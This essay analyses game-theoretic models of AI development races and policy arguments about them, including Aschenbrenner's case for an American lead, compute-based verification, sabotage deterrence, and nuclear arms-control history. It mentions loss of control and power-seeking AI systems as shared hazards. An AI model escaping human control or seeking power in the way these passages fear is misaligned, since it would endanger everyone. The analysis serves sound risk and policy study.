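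## What do published models of risky races find?

The best-known models of dangerous technology races are about how much safety a state already in a race would give up for speed. Several newer ones are about whether rivals would race at all. All of them show what rational competitors would do if certain assumptions were true, not how governments have been observed to behave, and changing one assumption can reverse a result.

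### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later models borrow much of its structure. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because they never finish an AI.

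A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any of the *n* teams is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s*·*e* more than losing, so the expected gain is *ε*·*s*·*e*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

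*s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Enmity lowers safety because it makes beating a rival more valuable. Extra teams lower it because each team is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to be the ones that count. A high *μ* raises safety, since differences in ability then decide the race and cutting corners gains little.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. They don't, because a team facing a fully safe rival could raise its own expected payoff by being slightly less safe.

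This result depends on the assumption that safety precautions always slow a team down. If precautions also made an AI more useful, teams would have less reason to skip them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. In its economic model, computing power makes it ever cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking the result still takes human time. A firm that uses unchecked AI keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk, so skipping the checks can be rational for each firm. Having AI check AI is a poor substitute, because the two systems may share blind spots. The paper is mainly about an economy, but a government would face the same shortage of people able to check its systems.

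Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also cannot leave the race, so the model can show why they skimp on safety but not whether they would have been willing to stay out.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to a race with *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
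|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

*Chance of disaster.*

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and precautions if it is strong. The strongest team wins, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That isn't worth doing if the leader's safety level is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. A leader 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2. Close races are more common than races between weak teams. Two random teams are within a tenth of the capability range of each other 19 percent of the time, while both are in the bottom tenth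 1 percent of the time.

If enmity and *μ* are both low, however, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to have low capability. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent. More often, extra competitors raise the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that fragmentation shifts an industry's fixed pool of resources toward speed.

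In real research, the team with the highest score does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*m*·*k*₁) / [exp(*m*·*k*₁) + exp(*m*·*k*₂)].

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a higher *k* improves a state's chance of winning. When *m* is 0, winning is pure luck, and when it is very large, the state with the higher *k* almost always wins. A lead of 0.2 in *k* gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 77 percent chance if *m* is 6.

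Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether revealing capabilities makes a race safer. In a very decisive race, two states that learn they are close will both cut corners on safety. In a less decisive one, they gain little by doing so, and disclosure prevents a weak state from mistakenly thinking it is close behind and taking risks as a result. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. A race in which no state knows any capability, even its own, is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

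This suggests disclosure helps most early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and it spent heavily on finishing first.

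Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical examples are less convincing. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They use this as a case of private information and a large perceived gap. For public information and a small gap, they use the space race, which began when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957. The same two rivals illustrate opposite conditions at the same time, so the examples depend heavily on how each race is classified. Neither example involved an accident that could harm every country, as the model's disaster does.

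Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can contribute to a disaster. Both states then choose less safety, because part of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to its rival. The original assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster therefore looks optimistic for AI, since a laboratory could lose control of a system before anyone has won.

### The size of a lead

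A close race is not always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn to use the same version more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe. Each state loses 1 in a disaster, while a defeated state loses *e*, which is always less than 1.

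In this model, a follower that is far behind and has little chance of winning tends to wait. If it is closer and enmity is high, it may gamble on a version of the technology it doesn't fully understand. Catching up would make it more cautious, because it could then get the same performance with less risk. A tie is therefore safer than a gap when enmity is high and the follower's technology is fairly effective, but otherwise a gap is usually safer.

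Stafford and colleagues' result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because a lead has different effects in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can give up some of its lead to take precautions, and it loses that option when a rival catches up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that catches up has also learned how to avoid accidents. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the research that makes a system more capable also makes it easier to control.

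If the follower is reckless, the leader may deploy a riskier version itself to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues found that this motive disappears when the hazard is private, because the follower's accident would not hurt the leader. A shared hazard can therefore give a state an extra reason to hurry, although the main results about safety and gaps also hold for private hazards.

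Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead to a more dangerous race. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If a state's most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20 percent per deployment, both states wait, and if the follower catches up, they use a less powerful version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each deployment safer but raise the chance that the race ended in disaster. Further improvements would reduce the danger, since the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions.

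Helping a rival with safety reduces the danger if the rival would go ahead regardless, but a modest improvement can backfire if fear of an accident was holding the rival back. This is less likely when enmity is high, since states may already be using their riskiest systems. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work first on making a less powerful version safe.

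*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both states gain by keeping it. When the prize for winning is large, however, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states falls within certain limits.

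Enmity has a more consistent effect than information or the size of a lead. In all three models of safety choices, more enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. Enmity here measures how much a state would lose if its rival won, which depends on more than hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take extreme risks to build a slightly better fighter jet. Friendly states might take larger risks if they expected the winner to dominate everyone else.

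### Racing or holding back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman ask whether states would enter a race to superintelligence at all. They call this choice a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too.

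Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that a system able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if people lost control of it, and that a rival who saw it coming might attack to stop it. Even if neither happened, the few people controlling the system could use it to overthrow their own government. Loss of control and war endanger both states, while a coup mainly endangers the state that built the system.

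The argument works against someone whose reason for racing is that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful. But the payoffs illustrate an assurance game and don't prove that states face one. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So the case for an assurance game depends on winning alone being worse than mutual restraint.

Abraham and colleagues leave that open in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, despite the title. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops at the normal pace against an accelerating rival has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one-half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

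(0.5 − *x*)·(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and an assurance game if the left side is smaller. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating raises the chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16. Mutual caution is then stable if the shared cost is more than 16.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country always does better to accelerate if its rival is already doing so. They acknowledge that this could change if a second racer added to the risk.

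In another version of the model, AGI might arrive in any round, and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, accelerating against a cautious rival still brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, normal development can offset that gain by earning about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 6 more. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI seems close. It is harder still if accelerating also earns more in the meantime, which seems likely if it leads to better products.

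Tan assumes that the race has already begun, that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster harms both sides equally, so the harm does not affect the decision to deploy. In this model, a larger possible disaster widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect the result to be bad on balance. The pressure to be first stays the same, while the benefit needed to justify the risk rises. Making the developer bear enough of the cost of a disaster, or sharing the prize with the loser, can remove the suicide region in the model. A smaller accident beforehand deters no one, because it does not shrink the prize for being first.

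Rivals have more options in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' maximum. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety research allows.

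Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the two firms together do better by pacing once racing carries an effective disaster risk above 5 percent a year. But a firm that pulls ahead takes profit from its rival, so the firms may not choose what is best for both. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is stable when the risk is low enough, either racing or pacing can be stable at intermediate risks, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high enough. The middle range resembles an assurance game. Faster safety research favours pacing, because the firms give up less profit by waiting for it. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

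Openness helps in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much they could gain by reducing safety. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if a state that learns of a rival's acceleration can still respond.

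In two other works, cooperation also depends on how costly a race would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) calculates the cost thresholds at which racing or pausing is in two states' own interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to a series of AGI games could create conditions for cooperation.

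### Why the models disagree

| Model | Hazard | Information | Racers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Shared | None, private or public | Any number of teams | More enmity raises the danger; more teams and more information usually do |
| Stafford and colleagues | Shared; private in an extension | Public | Two states; more in an extension | Safer technology can make a race more dangerous; a tie can be safer than a gap |
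| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Shared | None, private or public | Two states | Public knowledge is safer than private unless small leads are decisive |
| Katzke and Futerman | Mostly shared | States know the stakes but not each other's choice | Two states | Assurance game |
| Abraham and colleagues | Shared | Same estimates of risk and reward | Two countries | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game, depending on the cost |
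| Tan | Shared | Uncertain value of AGI | Two players | A larger disaster does not deter deployment |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Shared | Public, or hidden for a time | Two firms | Low risk brings racing; high risk brings pacing |
| Catalini and colleagues | Mostly shared | Checking is costly | Many firms | Using unchecked AI can be rational for each firm |

The models disagree partly because they give rivals different choices. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. assume that everyone races and study how careful each racer is. Their results resemble a prisoner's dilemma in that all the racers could gain if they were all more careful. But the results don't show that a state would start a race against a rival that held back.

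Katzke and Futerman consider the choice of whether to race. Their answer differs from Tan's partly because Tan's model begins later, with states that already expect a race, so it can't show whether those states could have avoided one. The two conclusions are compatible because an assurance game can end in either restraint or a race.

The remaining disagreement is about how bad it is to lose. Stafford and colleagues assume disaster is always worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state concerned above all with survival might consider being at a rival's mercy as bad as extinction. Such a state would run almost any risk to avoid losing. The models assume these preferences, so they cannot show how American or Chinese leaders would compare defeat with disaster, or whether either government would believe the other's promise to wait.

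## If the danger is shared, why might a state race anyway?

Many people who favour racing accept that advanced AI could endanger everyone but still think their own country, usually the United States, should develop it first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind such proposals: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or probably will. They first argue that racing would be dangerous for the winner even if all four were true, and then question the assumptions about domination and about a rival racing.

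### A lead could buy time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, that a lead makes AI safer. He thinks the worst situation is a close race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get superintelligence first. A country with "a healthy lead" could slow down when it mattered most and put extra work into alignment while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. In his view, a lead would also strengthen the United States in negotiations, so Washington could oversee an international safety regime.

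In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, which supports part of this. But a country has to hurry to get the lead, and hurrying leaves less time for safety research. Suppose that superintelligence is 24 months away at a normal pace, 12 months away for a country that races, and 15 months away for a rival that also races. The leader can then spend its three-month lead on safety, which gives its researchers 15 months in all. They would have had 24 if neither country had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the general point that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

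Aschenbrenner could answer that three months with the most capable systems are worth more than a year with weaker ones. Findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong ones can do some of the research themselves, as Chen and colleagues' experiments showed for failures that people can already measure. He could also say that the 24 months were never available, because China would have raced anyway. If both answers are right, the lead is worth having. The second answer needs evidence about China's intentions.

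A leader must also be willing to give up part of its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers know how to handle AI safely up to some level of capability, and the danger begins when their systems pass it. Tests can show that a system is about to pass that level, but this helps only if the developer can stop. Competition makes stopping harder. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes the effect on companies in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically reported only days or weeks of outside testing. Brundage grants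 that better procedures explain some of the change. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned, which makes it doubtful that the administration would give up part of a lead to align it.

The lead might not last long either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five is enough to keep out a determined state. A rival that stole a model's weights could catch up without repeating the research.

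Aschenbrenner has to assume that China would accept American terms in talks rather than attack before the American lead became decisive. A lead can also make the country ahead less interested in a deal. In 1912 Britain was safely ahead of Germany at sea and saw no reason to make the political concessions Germany wanted in return for an agreement.

### Defeat may look as bad as disaster

During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the same reasoning to return. They warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). They do not recommend this, and write that it would amount to "global Russian roulette" if several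 powers reasoned this way.

Aschenbrenner explains why someone might find the gamble acceptable. He fears that an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control its own people completely. If such rule could last forever, it is not absurd to consider it comparable to extinction. In the two-state game described earlier, a government that considered defeat exactly as bad as disaster would join its rival's race even if joining raised the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 99 percent.

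As the game also showed, fear of defeat is a reason to answer a race but not to begin one, though people often use "Better dead than Red" to argue for beginning one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

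They also suggest that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. A conquered people, unlike an extinct one, might one day recover its freedom. Even a state that won the race could still suffer the outcome Aschenbrenner fears, through the kind of coup at home that Katzke and Futerman describe.

### The rival is visible and the hazard is not

Officials naturally tend to deal with threats they can see, such as a rival's data centres, models and armed forces. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control, and Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

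But the rival's superintelligence is no more visible than the hazard, since both depend on the same future systems. If those systems are decades away, China could not dominate the world with them before then, so there is no need to hurry. If they are close, the hazard is close too. A government that doubts the whole idea of superintelligence can still compete for the ordinary economic and military benefits of AI, but it has no reason to sacrifice safety for a decisive advantage it doesn't expect anyone to get.

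A more careful version of the argument is that the danger is less likely than the advantage, because it arises only if the system is misaligned as well as powerful. This is true, but nobody knows how much work it will take to align such a system. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state that races is betting that it won't take much. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compares hoping that the danger never arrives to driving towards a cliff and expecting to run out of petrol first.

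Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and technical research, and he expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Governments that started work on an agreement only after a disaster made the danger obvious might not have time to finish it.

### Nobody could check a promise to stop

Even a government that would prefer mutual restraint may race if it cannot tell whether its rival is cheating. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. To find out what a model was for, inspectors would need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear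 inspectors cause less alarm because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states will think the harm from AI inspections outweighs the benefit of restraint, and would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies whose members agreed to make military AI recognisable, for instance with special hardware or digital watermarks.

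Brundage is more hopeful, because the most advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips. A few companies make them, and the data centres that hold them are large and use a lot of electricity. Each chip can perform only so many calculations a second, so if inspectors know how many chips a country has, they can ask it to account for how it uses them and see how much computing power is left over. A country with a million chips that could account for 950,000 of them would have at most 50,000 for a secret project. Brundage also thinks that special hardware could confirm certain facts about a model without revealing the rest. To deter cheating, states could make access to new chips depend on compliance, or even build a remote off-switch into the chips.

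He admits several weaknesses. A company can operate chips in another country, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and outside signs alone probably won't show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

This last weakness is central for Vaynman and Volpe, who are mainly interested in limits on weapons. It matters less for loss of control, because a misaligned system could be equally dangerous whether a ministry or a company had trained it. If an agreement covered every very large training run, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. They would still have to check that developers had met the safety rules, which could expose secrets. An agreed limit on computing power would be easier to check, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to put superintelligence within reach of people with widely available hardware. Such a limit might therefore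 make an agreement workable for some years, which could be long enough to improve alignment, but not permanently.

### What if the prize is smaller?

The arguments for racing mostly assume that the winner could dominate the loser. In the RAND volume, Fearon doubts that it could if the loser has nuclear weapons, because a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. AGI would change this only if it allowed its owner to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

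Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port, and faster economic growth would not make the enemy's cities safer either. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country win less vital territory or fight an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, but those are familiar military advantages.

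If he is right, the motive to race weakens even if AI poses no shared hazard. Suppose that in the two-state game the risk of disaster is zero and racing costs each state 3 in money and lost trade. With the original stakes, a gain of 10 for victory and a loss of 20 for defeat, a state still gains 7 by racing alone, and against a racing rival it loses 8 by racing and 20 by holding back. If both stakes are a tenth as large, a state loses 2 by racing alone, and against a racing rival it loses 3.5 by racing and 2 by holding back, so it does better to hold back whether or not its rival races.

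A state will also accept less risk when the stakes are smaller. Without the cost of 3, cutting the stakes to a tenth lowers the risk at which a state would refuse to start a race from 9.1 percent to about 1 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the prize for other reasons. The winner might need to be many steps ahead to dominate anyone, and theft or sabotage could keep the gap small. They include this doubt in a series of payoff tables, combined below. Only the order of the numbers matters.

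| Stage of their argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and perhaps deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game begins as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as an assurance game. The extra danger in the second row does not change what either state should do, since racing is still better whether the other state races or holds back. The smaller prize removes the gain from racing alone, and the benefits of cooperation then make mutual restraint the best outcome for both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get this result partly because they subtract the extra danger only when both states race. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and including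 that risk would have strengthened their case.

Fearon's argument has two limits. First, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AGI will do, and that AI companies have good commercial reasons to exaggerate its effects. A government might therefore race for a prize that doesn't exist. Second, nuclear deterrence works against governments because they have cities to lose, and an AI system that had escaped human control would have none. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own account, so his argument is a reason to be calmer about China, but not about loss of control.

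### Could faster development steady relations?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on winning. In her chapter of the RAND volume, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, and so assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, there would be less time for such mistakes. AGI might then help prevent further mistakes, because a government could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. If rivals ran similar simulations, their forecasts might begin to agree.

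The comparison does not quite support the conclusion. Most of those crises happened after both countries had the bomb, so its arrival did not end the uncertainty. Kreps's argument also requires development to be open, not only fast. She suggests that governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use, but she concedes that a state that discloses its work while its rival hides its own may fall behind. The more a government believes it is in a race, the less willing it will be to disclose its work.

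Brundage thinks speed itself causes crises. One of his examples is a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less to gain by hurrying.

The failures she considers are mostly bad advice and misunderstandings between governments, rather than AI systems that resist correction. A fast and open race could therefore improve relations between Washington and Beijing while increasing the danger of losing control of AI. Openness would help with both problems, and governments could be open without racing so fast.

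### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a middle course between racing and relying on promises, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres or power supplies. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also defend the proposal as a prediction, replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

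The proposal treats AI mainly as a power threat. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument, starting from great powers' fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about loss of control and about terrorists with AI, and a state might attack a reckless project for either reason. But if a state could prove that its superintelligence was perfectly obedient, that could reassure a rival that feared a shared hazard, while a rival that feared domination would have more reason to attack, because an obedient system makes a better weapon. Under this kind of deterrence, being careful doesn't protect a state from attack. The proposal is meant to turn the fear that drives the Thucydides Trap into a reason for restraint.

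Sabotage might still reduce the shared danger by slowing everyone down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think it deserves study as a way to gain time for alignment research and for agreements. They are unsure whether states should try it, partly because it might not work for long. Saboteurs can damage a data centre, but they cannot stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips, which may eventually let a dangerous project run without a large building that is easy to find.

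They also worry about war. Developers will probably improve their security, using AI to help find weak points. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country. A government might order one because it wrongly believed a particular data centre was training the decisive model. Deterrence also fails if a state doesn't know or doesn't believe that others will attack, and there is no obvious level of capability at which everyone would expect an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over work that looked harmless, though they think visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change that.

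Mueller adds that the small attacks that would come first might become common, because a state that expects to hide its part in sabotage has little reason to fear retaliation. One of these attacks could then lead to something larger. The scheme also works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. America's AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly in private hands, so Washington would find it hard to keep the industry vulnerable even if it wanted to reassure Beijing.

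Sabotage could make misalignment worse. A state that expected attacks would want AI systems good at defeating an enemy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that this would encourage power-seeking, though they add that states would probably train such systems anyway. It is therefore unclear whether the time gained would outweigh the damage, and I would not count on a scheme that needs both sides to stay vulnerable and avoid serious mistakes.

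### Who believes in a race?

There may not be a race to join. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction" examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance, and concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). It found that neither Chinese officials' public statements nor the available evidence on investment and resources supported the claim. Even American warnings about the race assume that it exists. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) describes the two countries as racing for supremacy while reporting analysts' fears that they will drive humanity "off a cliff".

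Much of the lobbying about an AI race comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if governments believe they are in one. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China. Some of the people involved no doubt believe what they say, as did many of the British politicians who overestimated German shipbuilding in 1909.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were letting anyone download many of the best models. American policy has also been inconsistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing.

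Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Cai, writing from Shanghai the same year, described a Chinese fear of remaining second permanently. Public evidence is also a poor guide to a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain their research by espionage and then put the technology to better use. China would then be competing seriously without racing to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is therefore good evidence about where the story comes from but weaker evidence about what Beijing will do next.

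If only the United States believes there is a race, China is in effect holding back. The United States then cannot justify its speed by saying that China would build superintelligence anyway, and it could reduce the danger by slowing down without an agreement. But China may not hold back for long if it sees the United States racing for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he claims to describe. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence.

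The United States could also make the opposite mistake. If China were racing in secret and the Americans did not believe it, they could lose a lead that they later needed. Better intelligence about Chinese projects and stronger protection against theft would help in either case, and neither requires American companies to do less work on safety.

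## Have rivals restrained themselves before over a danger they shared?

Rival states have sometimes held back because of a danger they shared, but they have seldom given up much power to do so. The nuclear age provides the best test, because American and Soviet leaders had to consider the danger their own weapons posed to their own people, as well as the kinds of ratios and alliances that Britain and Germany had bargained over in their naval talks before 1914. Fallout from a nuclear test could drift back over the country that carried it out, a false alarm could start a war that nobody wanted, and an attacker could expect retaliation.

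### The attempt to give up the bomb

Two months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, President Harry Truman told Congress that the hope of civilisation lay in international arrangements leading, if possible, to "the renunciation of the use and development of the atomic bomb" (Cirincione, *Lessons Lost*, 2005). Many people expected any future major war to destroy cities on both sides. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that this fear, so soon after a terrible war, turned ideas that would normally have looked naive into official policy.

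The American plan began with a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone could not stop a state from building bombs in secret, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Individual countries would keep only safer work, such as running power stations. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a monopoly if the scheme collapsed.

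Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it harsher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue with the plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish its own violators. They would consider how to enforce the ban only afterward, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

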